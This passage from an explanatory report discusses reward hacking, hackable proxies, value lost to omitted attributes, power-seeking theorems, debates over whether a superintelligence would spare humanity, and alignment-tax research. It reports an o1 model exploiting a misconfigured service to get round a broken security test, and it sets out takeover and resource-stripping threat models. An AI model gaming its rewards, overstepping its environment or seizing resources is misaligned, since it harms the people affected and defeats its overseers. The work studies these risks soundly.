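Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, apply the same test to reward functions, which score what a learning agent does. They call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if, for some pair of policies (ways of behaving), one policy scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true reward. In the terms above, the two rewards are unhackable if they never conflict within the set of policies under consideration.

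Their main example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy and true rewards form an unhackable pair, because the kitchen adds at most 1 and so can't reverse a difference in the other rooms. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable. Cleaning the attic alone earns a proxy reward of 1 and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 but is worth 2.

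The robot in this example can clean any combination of rooms, including all three, so skipping the kitchen does not help it clean the attic. A robot rewarded only for cleaning the attic gets the highest possible proxy reward whether or not it cleans the other rooms. This reward can therefore be hackable even though the rooms do not compete for the robot's time or energy.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if a proxy and the true reward are unhackable over a broad class of policies, then either they rank all the policies identically or one of them rates all the policies as equally good. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It also assumes that the set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means that starting from some policy, the agent can slightly adjust the probabilities of its actions in every direction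 and stay within the set. The result still holds when the set includes only policies that do well on the proxy.

In the theorem, a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, just as the farm's total is a sum of mutton and wool. When two such sums have different relative weights and the agent can move in any direction, some small move always raises one and lowers the other. From any point inside the ellipse, the farm could add 0.01 of mutton and give up 0.02 of wool, which would raise the proxy score and lower the total. Mutton is therefore a hackable proxy even when *ρ* is 0.8 and maximising mutton gives people 95 per cent of the best total.

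Skalse and colleagues prove a different result for a finite set of policies that do not all lead to the same behaviour. In that case, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from it but does not rank them all equally. The robot's reward for two of three rooms is an example. The proof shows only that some unhackable proxy exists, so a designer who leaves out a particular attribute could still have a hackable one.

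Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts conflicts that an optimiser is very unlikely to meet. They also stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to cause reward hacking. Their theorem shows that a designer usually can't rule out conflict by choosing the proxy well, and has to know which changes the system will make. It doesn't show that an omitted attribute will fall, because it makes no assumption about resources.

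*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to that practical question. It assumes a proxy that correlates with the true reward under an existing way of behaving, called the base policy. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy had. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

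If the farm's present state represents the base policy, the total starts at 0 and maximising mutton raises it for all three values of *ρ*, so there is no reward hacking by this definition. If the farm is already at the best outcome for people, maximising mutton lowers the total and counts as reward hacking, provided that the proxy meets the correlation condition. Because the definition concerns the total, not any single attribute, an omitted attribute can fall heavily without reward hacking. When *ρ* is −0.8, for example, wool falls by 0.8 but the total still rises to 0.2.

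Experiments with learning agents show a pattern like the one on the farm. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier work in which optimising a proxy at first raised both the proxy and the true reward, but then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. In one of those studies, Pan and colleagues (2022) built flawed rewards by hand for nine settings, and optimisation led to reward hacking in five. As with the British doctors, early gains are weak evidence of what further optimisation will do. The agent may have run out of slack when the true reward collapsed, or it may have found a new way to exploit an error in the reward.

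### The angle between a measure and what people value

A designer needs to know both whether two goods conflict and how much is lost by using an incomplete measure. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by two numbers: risk, which represents the chance events that affect the measure, and distortion, which represents how far the measure directs effort away from what the employer values.

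We can picture distortion as the angle between two arrows. One arrow shows how much each activity adds to the measure, and the other shows how much each adds to value. The cosine of the angle expresses how well the arrows agree. When they point the same way, the cosine is 1 and rewarding the measure encourages the right mix of activities. When they are at right angles, the cosine is 0 and a small reward for the measure adds nothing of value.

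On the farm, the activity that raises mutton adds 1 to the measure, and breeding adds 0. When *ρ* is 0.8, they add 1.8 and 0.6 to the total value of mutton and wool. The angle between the arrows (1, 0) and (1.8, 0.6) is about 18 degrees, and its cosine is 0.95. When *ρ* is 0, the angle is 45 degrees and the cosine is 0.71. When *ρ* is −0.8, the angle is about 72 degrees and the cosine is 0.32. In this example, the cosine equals the share of the best possible total that people get when the program maximises mutton.

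In all three cases, the objective counts mutton and omits wool, and people value the two equally. Only the farming technology differs, and it changes the outcome from nearly perfect to poor. A designer who knows only which attributes an objective omits therefore can't tell how serious the omission is.

An employer who also has to compensate a worker for effort gets a smaller share of the greatest possible gain. If the cost of effort rises with the square of effort, the worker is indifferent to risk, and the employer chooses the best strength of reward, that share is the square of the cosine. It is 90 per cent when *ρ* is 0.8, 50 per cent when *ρ* is 0 and 10 per cent when *ρ* is −0.8.

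These calculations assume that each activity has the same effect at every level. But wet pasture can run out, just as the doctors' spare minutes can. The farm can then produce more mutton only by slaughtering sheep younger, which widens the angle.

### Smooth frontiers and corners

Two different objectives can still have the same best point if the frontier has a corner. The ellipse has a smooth frontier, so at each point there is a single rate at which the farm can exchange wool for mutton. The best point for people is where this rate matches the relative value they place on the two goods, so an objective with different relative weights has a different best point. If the program counted wool at half its true value when *ρ* is 0.8, it would end with about 0.98 of mutton and 0.91 of wool, and the total would be slightly below the best possible.

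The rate of exchange between two goods jumps at a corner. Suppose a farm produces *s*₁ units of mutton and *s*₂ units of wool, neither of which can be negative, and its limits are 2*s*₁ + *s*₂ ≤ 15 for land and *s*₁ + 2*s*₂ ≤ 15 for labour. Both limits bind when the farm produces 5 units of each. From there, producing one more unit of either good means giving up 2 units of the other. This corner is optimal whenever a unit of wool is valued at more than half and less than twice a unit of mutton, so the designer can get the weights considerably wrong within that range without changing what the farm produces.

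This corner does not protect an attribute that the objective omits. A program that maximizes only mutton gives up 2 units of wool for each extra unit of mutton and ends with 7.5 units of mutton and no wool. The corner remains optimal for that program only if giving up wool yields no extra mutton, as in the flock with fixed proportions. Even there, if wool has zero weight, keeping it and throwing it away score the same, but any positive weight makes the program deliver all 5 units.

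Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove a general result about the worst outcome that wrong weights can produce. They build on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, but their agent's objective rises with every attribute that people value, so it omits none of them. They call this objective a tradeoff proxy because it can differ from human values only in how it trades one attribute for another.

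The theorem applies when the feasible set is bounded. Some tradeoff proxy will bring human value down to a given level below the best possible, or lower, exactly when some point on the frontier has that level of value or less. With such a proxy, value falls that far as the agent's power to optimise grows without limit, wherever the agent starts and whatever method it uses. The worst point on the frontier therefore matters more than the weights people hope for, because there is always some objective that leads to it.

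The farm's frontier runs from the point with the most mutton to the point with the most wool. When *ρ* is 0.8, these ends are close together and the lowest total on the frontier is 1.8. In the limit, optimizing any objective that counts both goods leaves people with at least that total. When *ρ* is −0.8, the lowest total on the frontier is 0.2. In the flock with fixed proportions, the frontier is a single point, with 5 units of each good, so every tradeoff proxy leads to the best outcome. Cross and colleagues call such a feasible set "sturdy" and consider it unnatural.

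They are probably right that exact corners of this kind are rare, but the damage can be limited without one. Where joint production is strong, the frontier can be short, and even its worst point may be nearly as good as its best.

The theorem shows that a bad proxy exists, but not that training is likely to produce it. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and note that estimating the likelihood would require a probability distribution over proxies. The theorem also depends on the proxy rising with every attribute. Elsewhere in the paper, they allow the proxy to be any continuous function that nearly agrees with human values in almost all states, and then a catastrophic proxy always exists.

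Cross and colleagues illustrate the attribute theorem with an AI system that runs a restaurant and whose objective depends on both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With a fixed budget, it can buy expensive ingredients for a few excellent meals or cheap ones for many poor meals. They draw a feasible set whose frontier extends to a point with the most meals and no satisfaction, and show that an objective can rise with both attributes and still be highest at that point.

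That conclusion depends on the shape of the frontier they drew. If unhappy customers stop coming, a restaurant can't serve the most meals while leaving everyone dissatisfied. Suppose orders begin to fall once satisfaction drops below 40 out of 100. Points below 40 then have fewer meals as well as less satisfaction, so they aren't on the frontier, and even a system rewarded only for meals has a reason to keep satisfaction at 40. In a hospital kitchen, whose patients can't easily eat elsewhere, the number of meals would not depend on satisfaction in this way, and the frontier could extend to zero satisfaction.

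## Does greater capability ease the competition or sharpen it?

The restaurant, the farm and the lane each had a fixed set of options. A more capable system keeps the old options and gains new ones. This doesn't necessarily favour the attributes its objective omits, because having more options doesn't determine which one the system will choose. Much depends on whether the new options come from a bigger budget, from getting more out of each unit of that budget, or from a new technique.

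### A bigger budget

A budget can grow because somebody buys more computers or gives the system longer to work. In the earlier example based on Wang and Huang's model, an AI system gave unmeasured coherence half the weight of measured accuracy, so it spent 20 per cent of its effort on coherence, while its designers would have spent 50 per cent. Because each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, these shares are the same at any budget. In the table, the original budget is 1.

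| Budget | Accuracy | Coherence | Coherence if the designers divided the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1.79 | 0.89 | 1.41 |

When the budget quadruples, coherence doubles. It now exceeds the 0.71 that the designers' own division would have achieved with the old budget, so the bigger budget more than makes up for the flawed objective. But coherence also falls further short of what the designers' division would achieve with the same budget, with the gap doubling from 0.26 to 0.52.

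Coherence rises because accuracy has diminishing returns. Each further unit of effort adds less accuracy, until some of the new effort raises the system's objective more if it goes to coherence. If accuracy rose in direct proportion to effort, the system would put a sixteenth of a unit into coherence at either budget, so coherence would stay at 0.25 and all the added effort would go to accuracy.

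If coherence has an effective weight of zero, it gets none of the budget, however large the budget is. Quadrupling the budget raises accuracy from 1 to 2 and leaves coherence at zero. A very small weight is only slightly better in practice. If coherence were weighted at a hundredth of its true worth, the budget would have to grow about 5,000-fold before coherence reached 0.71.

### More output from each unit of effort

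Now suppose the budget stays at 1 but better software doubles the quality that a given amount of effort produces. The effect on coherence depends on which quality the software improves.

| What becomes twice as productive | Share of effort on coherence | Accuracy | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Both | 20% | 1.79 | 0.89 |
| Accuracy only | 6% | 1.94 | 0.24 |
| Coherence only | 50% | 0.71 | 1.41 |

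Doubling the productivity of effort on both accuracy and coherence has the same effect as quadrupling the budget. Doubling it for accuracy alone cuts coherence by nearly half, because each unit of effort put into coherence could now produce twice as much accuracy instead.

The flawed objective causes only part of this fall. With the same software, the designers would also shift effort towards accuracy, and their best level of coherence would drop from 0.71 to 0.45. When the system divides the effort, the sum of accuracy and coherence still rises from 1.34 to 2.18. But engineers find it easier to improve what they can measure, so software that helps only accuracy is probably more common than software that helps only coherence.

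Greater efficiency is better for an omitted attribute when the proxy attribute has an upper limit. The cleaning robot needed all 120 minutes of the evening to clean a home with 120 square metres of floor. A robot twice as fast would finish in an hour and, if it then docked, leave an hour of quiet. In a home with 240 square metres of floor, it would still run all evening.

Demand for AI computing has so far grown faster than its efficiency. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that the electricity needed for each AI task is falling rapidly, and Enlit, a trade publication, puts the recent fall at a factor of ten or more a year. Yet electricity use by data centres rose by 17 per cent in 2025, and by about 50 per cent in those that focus on AI, because growth in the number of people using AI outweighed the savings on each task.

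### New techniques

Suppose an AI tutor has ten hours with a pupil and is rewarded for raising the pupil's test score. It knows one method, discussing problems, and each hour of it adds 1 unit to the pupil's test score and 1 unit to their curiosity. After ten hours the pupil has gained 10 units of each, even though the tutor gives curiosity no weight, because the method produces both together.

Then the tutor discovers a form of drill that adds 1.2 units to the score each hour and nothing to curiosity. It uses drill for all ten hours, and the pupil gains 12 units of score and no curiosity. The feasible set has grown, since the old outcome is still available and so are mixtures, such as 11 units of score and 5 of curiosity from five hours of each method. But if people value the two equally, the discovery has reduced the total from 20 to 12.

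Even if the drill produced only 1.01 units of score an hour, the tutor would give up all 10 units of curiosity to gain a tenth of a unit of score. Joint production protects an omitted attribute only while it is the most efficient way to produce the measured good.

Giving curiosity a little weight in the tutor's objective can help more here than it does with a growing budget. If each unit of curiosity counted for more than a fifth of a unit of score, an hour of discussion would add more to the objective than an hour of drill, and the pupil would keep all 10 units of curiosity.

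New techniques can also increase the omitted attribute. If the tutor had found a method that added 1.2 units of score and 2 of curiosity, it would have adopted that method just as readily, because it selects methods by their effect on scores. The effect on curiosity therefore depends on whether the methods that are best for scores tend to be good for curiosity too. If people chose the old method partly because it produced curiosity, a tutor that ignores curiosity is likely to replace it with one that produces less.

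In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares points out that the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car. People no longer needed to keep horses for transport. He expects that cultured meat could do the same to cattle. He adds that the remaining horses are mostly there because some people like them, which in this report's terms means that their owners' objective includes them.

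A capable system may find a way to raise its score without producing any of the quality being measured. Wang and Huang conjecture that beyond some threshold of capability, an agent will stop exploiting gaps in its evaluation and start to degrade the evaluation itself. They also argue that an agent with more tools has more qualities to neglect, because each tool and each pair of tools can be used well or badly. If every pair interacts, ten tools bring at least 55 qualities and twenty bring at least 210, so designers would have to expand their evaluation about fourfold to keep up. However, this only counts the attributes an objective omits, and some of the new ones may improve along with the measured qualities.

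### When is a region worth stripping?

The tutor chooses among ways of teaching, but a far more capable system might choose among uses of the land, sunlight and matter that people need to live. Acquiring resources is a convergent instrumental goal, meaning that it helps with many different final goals. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model an agent that doesn't care what happens in some part of the world and ask whether it would leave that part alone.

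Their universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step the agent allocates resources among the regions, and a region's share determines what the agent can do there. Its actions can use up resources or yield new ones. Resources include energy, matter, and technology that converts one resource into another. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states, and it is indifferent to a region if it values all of that region's states equally.

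The central theorem concerns a region to which the agent is indifferent. Suppose the agent can extract resources there with no lasting loss, using only resources that its plans for other regions leave idle, and that the extracted resources would let it achieve more utility elsewhere than it ever could without them. Then every optimal plan extracts resources from the region. The region contributes the same utility whether or not the agent extracts anything, so a plan that extracts resources and achieves more elsewhere is better than the best plan that takes nothing.

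The Bit Universe is a toy example that illustrates the result. Each region is a row of cells marked 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns the cell into an X and releases a unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to switch a cell between 0 and 1. Its utility is the number of 1s in the regions it cares about.

Suppose people live in a region of eight cells, and the agent's score depends only on the number of 1s in another region, which contains eight 0s. If the agent leaves the people's region alone, it has to burn four of its own cells to switch the other four, and ends with four 1s. Burning all eight of the people's cells instead lets it switch all eight of its own and double its score, so it destroys the whole region where people live.

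The theorem is weaker than the example. It guarantees only that the agent takes something from the region, so an agent that put solar panels in an empty desert would satisfy it. The Bit Universe ends in ruin because every cell is equally good fuel and the agent loses nothing by burning one, so each cell has the exchange property by construction.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares therefore need a factual claim about Earth. They estimate that an average square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and, where plants grow, also holds around 100 million joules in living matter, a one-time supply equal to ten days of sunlight. Because humans already extract a surplus from these sources, Benson-Tilsen and Soares consider it implausible that a superintelligence, a machine far better than the best human minds in nearly every field, would find them not worth exploiting.

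Their model also addresses the physicist Frank Tipler's suggestion that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. Richer resources elsewhere do not protect a region because, as *But why would the AI kill us?* puts it, the agent "can just harvest both". This reply works if the agent has spare machines. If every machine would gather more on the asteroids, sending one to Earth would reduce the total gathered, so abundance elsewhere would delay the harvest of Earth. The delay would be short if the machines could build more machines.

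Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent is close to omniscient, and that their model can't show when an agent of limited abilities would find such plans. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, places their work among a series of theorems meant to formalize the idea that artificial agents will probably seek power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but that the claim might have limited predictive use.

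### Sunlight for Earth

A more careful argument for optimism relies on abundance. A superintelligence that controlled the solar system could leave people what they need by giving up only a tiny fraction of its resources.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) that a superintelligence wouldn't necessarily spare Earth just because doing so would take few resources. He imagines a superintelligence that builds a Dyson shell, a hypothetical structure around the Sun that captures its light. Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of that light, so the superintelligence would lose that share by leaving a hole for Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire with about $170 billion, for $77. Arnault can easily afford it, but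 he won't pay for something he doesn't want merely because it is cheap.

This is correct as a point about indifference, and the superintelligence's choice resembles the tutor's. The tutor gave up 10 units of curiosity to gain a tenth of a unit of score, and Yudkowsky's superintelligence gives up Earth to gain less than a billionth of its resources. Sparing people would take very little, but that protects them only if the agent places some value on sparing them. Yudkowsky says he is refuting only the argument that the size of the solar system is enough to keep people safe.

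The argument also assumes that the superintelligence always has a use for more energy. A system whose objective could be fully met might take the output of a few power stations and stop. Yudkowsky replies that a company wouldn't be satisfied with an AI that settled for one solar panel in the woods, and would build a more ambitious one. He adds that a system with a hundred goals would probably have at least one that more energy would always help a little.

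His evidence is an incident with o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. In a computer security test, the program o1 was supposed to break into failed to start. The model explored the network, found a misconfigured service, used it to start a new copy of the program and made that copy reveal the answer. This is good evidence that training on hard problems produces persistence and that persistent systems find techniques their designers didn't expect, but weak evidence that a system would keep gathering resources after solving its problem.

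A reader of the essay's LessWrong version, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, gave a counterexample. HexHex is a program that learned the board game Hex by maximising its chance of winning. That chance can't rise above certainty, so once the program is sure to win, it doesn't try to finish quickly, and its developers had trouble training it to do so. The game lasts longer as a result, but the opponent still loses.

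Another reader noticed that leaving a hole in the shell would not be enough to protect Earth. The shell would give off heat, which Earth would receive on top of its ordinary sunlight unless the builder directed the heat elsewhere or shielded the planet. This harm is a by-product, so it would occur even if the superintelligence had no use for Earth's share of the light. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, likewise wrote in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* that he considers pollution from rapid industrialisation a much more important and plausible danger than a Dyson shell.

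### How much does a little concern buy?

Christiano objects mainly to the assumption of complete indifference. He guesses that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Keeping Earth habitable might also slow its expansion, by closer to a month than a year, but he thinks this would reduce what it could eventually reach by only a minuscule share. With so little at stake, even a very slight preference about people would decide the matter. Humanity spends far more than a trillionth of its income, an amount he puts at about $100 a year, on preserving nature and on many other aims that most people care about only a little.

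Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a closely relevant theorem, which extends their result to an agent that cares somewhat about a region, provided that the agent gains more utility elsewhere than the region's state could ever affect. If utility is proportional to resources and the gain is a billionth of the agent's total utility, the theorem would not cover an agent for which the fate of Earth mattered more than that.

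An agent can fall outside the theorem and still be dangerous. In the Bit Universe, an agent that values 1s in the people's region turns what it can into 1s and burns nearly everything else, so a pattern that people liked still disappears. Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument about real preferences in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suggest that an AI with a slight wish to preserve humans would probably also want to edit them, much as human conservationists might remove parasites from nature if they could. It might also interpret "people" so broadly that it built a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

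These examples show that slight concern can go wrong in many ways, but not how often it would, because nobody can count the possible preferences of a superintelligence or say how training would select among them. In his reply to Christiano, Soares calls it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, though he expects it to make a replica to its own taste. Christiano accepts that a slight preference could also be hostile. He put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50 per cent, and took Soares to be arguing for a figure near 99.

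Readers of *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* disputed the Arnault comparison along similar lines. One noted that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, more than a million times $77. Others answered that he chose the causes himself, and that a stranger who asks for $77 has no special claim. Another reply was that people would be asking to keep something they already have, as if Arnault had taken over a small firm and its founder wanted the old $77 a year as a pension. Another reader argued that an AI could care a little about people but not enough to save them. If it would pay a dollar for someone's survival, and a habitat in a dismantled solar system costs more than that, the person dies.

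Rivalry among AI systems would make even tiny gains valuable. Christiano observed that expanding a few days sooner hardly changes what AI systems can obtain as a group, but it could give one of them a much larger share. A system at war might therefore sacrifice people for an advantage that would be negligible in peacetime. He considered this the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Here, the total amount of sunlight matters much less than how closely matched the systems are. Soares expected any such conflict to be short, because he thought a single AI could gain a decisive lead.

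### What comparative advantage guarantees

People might also protect themselves by being useful. The economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage shows that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| Country | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
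|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Sylvania is slower at both tasks, but it gives up only 1.5 buns for each hot dog it makes, while Freedonia gives up 2.25. If Freedonia makes extra buns and trades 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, each country gets everything it wanted in fewer hours.

The principle guarantees that such a bargain exists when the parties give up different amounts of one good to make another, provided that trading costs little and each party keeps its own labour and land. It doesn't guarantee that the weaker party earns enough to live on. A horse can have a comparative advantage in pulling carts and still earn less than the price of its hay. Yudkowsky points out that owners have sent such horses to the glue factory.

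Comparative advantage also doesn't rule out theft. Suppose people have a plot of land on which they can produce 10 units of value a day, and an AI could produce 100 there. If the law protects their title, they can rent the plot to the AI at any price between 10 and 100, and both sides gain. If the AI could seize and hold the plot at a cost of 60 a day, it would pay at most 60 in rent. If seizure cost only 5, it would pay at most 5, which is less than the 10 the people can produce there, so the two sides could not agree on a rent and the AI would take the plot. Comparative advantage is the same in all three cases, but the people's income depends on the law and the cost of breaking it.

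Greater capability probably makes it easier for an AI to take resources by force, at least if it has no equally powerful neighbours. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that their agent trades only while trade yields more than force. They think it reasonable to expect trade only while the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

Critics in the comments on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* think an attacker loses more by using force than this suggests. One points out that small countries with hardly any army usually survive beside strong ones, because war tends to leave both sides worse off than a compromise would. AI systems will also start out under property and contract law, and they may find it easier to grow rich within those laws than to overthrow them. The main objection is that once AI systems produce everything and people live on rents and taxes,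 the systems would all gain by agreeing to stop paying. The laws would then last only as long as the systems failed to coordinate.

Even secure property rights protect only what people own. Another commenter says that tenant farmers can peacefully lose the land they farm when a mechanised plantation offers the landlord a higher rent.

### Electricity for data centres

Households and data centres already bid for the same electricity. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data centres' consumption will roughly double, from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, and that consumption in AI-focused centres will triple. Data centres would still account for only about 3 per cent of global electricity demand in 2030.

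The pressure is much greater where the centres cluster. US electricity demand rose by 2 per cent in 2025, and IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand* attributes about half of that increase to data centres. PJM, which operates the country's largest grid, holds auctions to secure enough generating capacity for future peaks. According to TechRadar's *How do you know what's real?*, the price reached its legal cap for the third time in a row in the summer of 2026, and PJM still fell 6.8 gigawatts short of its reliability target. *Watchdogs Urge FERC To Address Data Center Cost Concerns* (Monterose, 2026) reports that in November Ohio's consumer advocate and other watchdogs asked the federal energy regulator to postpone PJM's December auction because data centres could push up household bills.

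Estimates of the cost vary with what they include. PJM's independent monitor calculates that data centres' growth has added $29.4 billion to the costs of PJM's power system, according to CNA's *US data centers slash electric bills with brief demand cuts*. A Cornell University study of four American grids counted only new infrastructure, according to Kantra's *AI data centers leave households paying billions in grid costs*. It found that data centres paid $3.12 billion of the $8.25 billion their growth required in 2025, and other customers paid the rest. The study also found that data centres had raised wholesale prices by 15 per cent in Virginia and 20 per cent in part of California, but it found no clear rise in New York or New England, which have few data centres.

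Data centres and households compete for electricity mainly when demand is highest. A grid needs enough wires and power stations to meet that peak, so at most other times it has spare capacity, and a data centre can run at full power without leaving less for anyone else. The Cornell researchers estimated that data centres could avoid many costly upgrades by using less power during just 22 hours a year.

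American pricing rules already encourage this, but they also affect who pays for the existing network. CNA cites an energy company's estimate that a large data centre in Texas can avoid $33.4 million in transmission charges by staying off the grid for one hour. The industry's trade association says such cuts lower everyone's costs by reducing the need for new capacity. Critics reply that households can't respond the same way and end up paying a larger share of the cost of existing wires. Both can be right, because cutting demand for an hour can relieve the shortage and also shift fixed costs onto households.

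These disputes show that computing and ordinary life both depend on electricity, and that when it is scarce, higher prices can hurt people even if nobody takes anything from them. They are weak evidence of how a superintelligence would treat Earth, because the buyers are companies that obey laws and pay for what they use, and much of the computing serves the same public that pays the bills. Supply can also grow, although building a power station or transmission line takes years. Future demand is uncertain too. Developers have asked to connect 1,066 gigawatts of data centres to American grids, but the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, cited by TechRadar, expects utilities to commit to only about 28 per cent of it, partly because developers submit the same project to several utilities.

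Regulators and companies are arguing over how to charge data centres for the costs they impose on households. In March 2026, according to Kantra, seven technology companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House pledge to pay for the new power generation and grid upgrades their data centres need. The pledge is voluntary, and Google has since complained to Texas regulators about a scenario in which it would pay about $1.4 billion in transmission charges over 20 years.

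## Does training language models on measured qualities cost unmeasured ones?

The qualities of a language model may compete for shared inputs during training, as data centres and households compete for electricity from the same grid. Meters record how much electricity each of them uses, but the inputs that a model's qualities share are harder to identify.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text (pretraining). They then adjust it in post-training by showing it good answers (supervised fine-tuning) or by rewarding it (reinforcement learning). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model or preference model, learns to predict their choices. The language model then learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. The proxy attributes are the qualities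 that the comparisons reflect. Anything else the model could already do, such as translation or arithmetic, is an omitted attribute.

Researchers call the loss of such abilities the alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a model's score on a general evaluation before safety training minus its score afterwards, so a negative tax means the score rose. A positive tax shows that an ability fell but not why, and a shortage of resources is only one possible reason.

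### What training can run out of

Suppose a developer wants a model to be both safe and good at mathematics. These two qualities could compete for the model's parameters, which are the numbers that determine its output, or for training steps, each of which adjusts those numbers slightly. They could compete for places in the training data, since adding 1,000 refusals to a dataset of fixed size means including 1,000 fewer proofs. They could also compete for space in the answer. If an answer is limited to 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a long safety check at the start leaves fewer tokens for the calculation.

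Developers who use RLHF usually also limit how far the model may move from its starting point. The model then maximises:

reward − *β* × KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀)

Here *π* is the model in training, *π*₀ is the starting model, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how differently the two distribute probability over possible answers. If the starting model refused 10 per cent of requests and the new one refuses 50 per cent, the divergence for that choice is about 0.51. The coefficient *β* sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

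*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a study by the AI company Anthropic, found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of this divergence for much of training. Doubling a gain therefore takes about four times the divergence. If safety and mathematics need unrelated changes to the model, their divergences add up, and the squares of the two gains must together fit within the allowance, as the squares of the four attributes did in the recommender example. In that case, the limit the developers chose creates a real trade-off between safety and mathematics.

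*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for practitioners, recommends lowering *β* to reduce the alignment tax, at some risk to safety. This advice is doubtful for abilities that no reward protects. A lower *β* gives the model more ways to satisfy several objectives, but it also lets training move the model further from its original abilities.

Parameters are less clearly a bottleneck than they seem. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), a single-author preprint, cites work in which removing about 3 per cent of a model's parameters compromised its safety without much effect on its usefulness. In other work, updating about 1 per cent of the parameters more than halved the success of attacks. As Canale points out, these results show that a few parameters can have a large effect, but they don't establish that each behaviour occupies a fixed number of them.

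### Angles and frontiers

The gradient of an objective is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises that objective fastest. A small step along one objective's gradient also raises a second objective if the cosine of the angle between their gradients is positive, and lowers it if the cosine is negative. For small changes within a fixed KL allowance, this cosine plays roughly the same role as *ρ* on the sheep farm, where *ρ* was the change in wool for each extra unit of mutton.

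*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) applies the test to safety and reasoning. When the two gradients conflict, each safety update harms reasoning in proportion to the step size. The paper proposes projecting the safety gradient to remove the part that opposes reasoning. Suppose both gradients have length 1 and their cosine is −0.6. The projected step leaves reasoning unchanged, to a first approximation, and delivers 64 per cent of the original safety gain. If the cosine is −0.95, it delivers only about 10 per cent. Projection therefore sacrifices more of the safety gain to protect reasoning as the conflict becomes more severe.

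The angle depends on the training data as well as the objectives. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) studies models that customers fine-tune on their own data. With no harmful examples in the data, the cosine between the customer's task and safety was 0.02, which made them almost independent. The cosine fell to −0.16 as the share of harmful examples grew. The number of parameters stayed the same, so a shortage of parameters does not explain the change.

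*Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) finds that the conflict between safety and other abilities is concentrated in particular attention heads, the components that carry information between words. Training the low-conflict heads gave the same safety gains as training the high-conflict ones, with much less damage to other abilities. A developer who updates the whole model may therefore damage those abilities more than the safety gain requires.

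A gradient describes only the next small step. According to *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), projecting updates away from sensitive directions protects a model's safety only temporarily during later fine-tuning, because the curvature of the problem bends training back towards those directions. *SAVeR$^2$* likewise rules out only a first-order loss in reasoning. It bounds the remaining loss by a sum of squared learning rates and gradient norms, which can grow over a long run.

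*Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (2026) compares the internal directions that represent different values in four models. The average angle was 64 to 72 degrees between harmlessness and helpfulness, and 79 to 84 degrees between helpfulness and honesty. These angles suggest that the models represent the values in partly similar ways, but a developer cannot tell from them whether training on one value will raise or lower another.

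Researchers can also measure conflict by training a series of models with different weights on two objectives and plotting the results. The outer edge of the plot, or frontier, shows the best trade-offs reached with that training method, but another method may improve both objectives at once. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, point out that adding weighted objectives can miss changes that would improve all of them. Their method adjusts conflicting gradients at each step, and they report better trade-offs than earlier methods achieved on Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models.

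### Helpful answers and harmless ones

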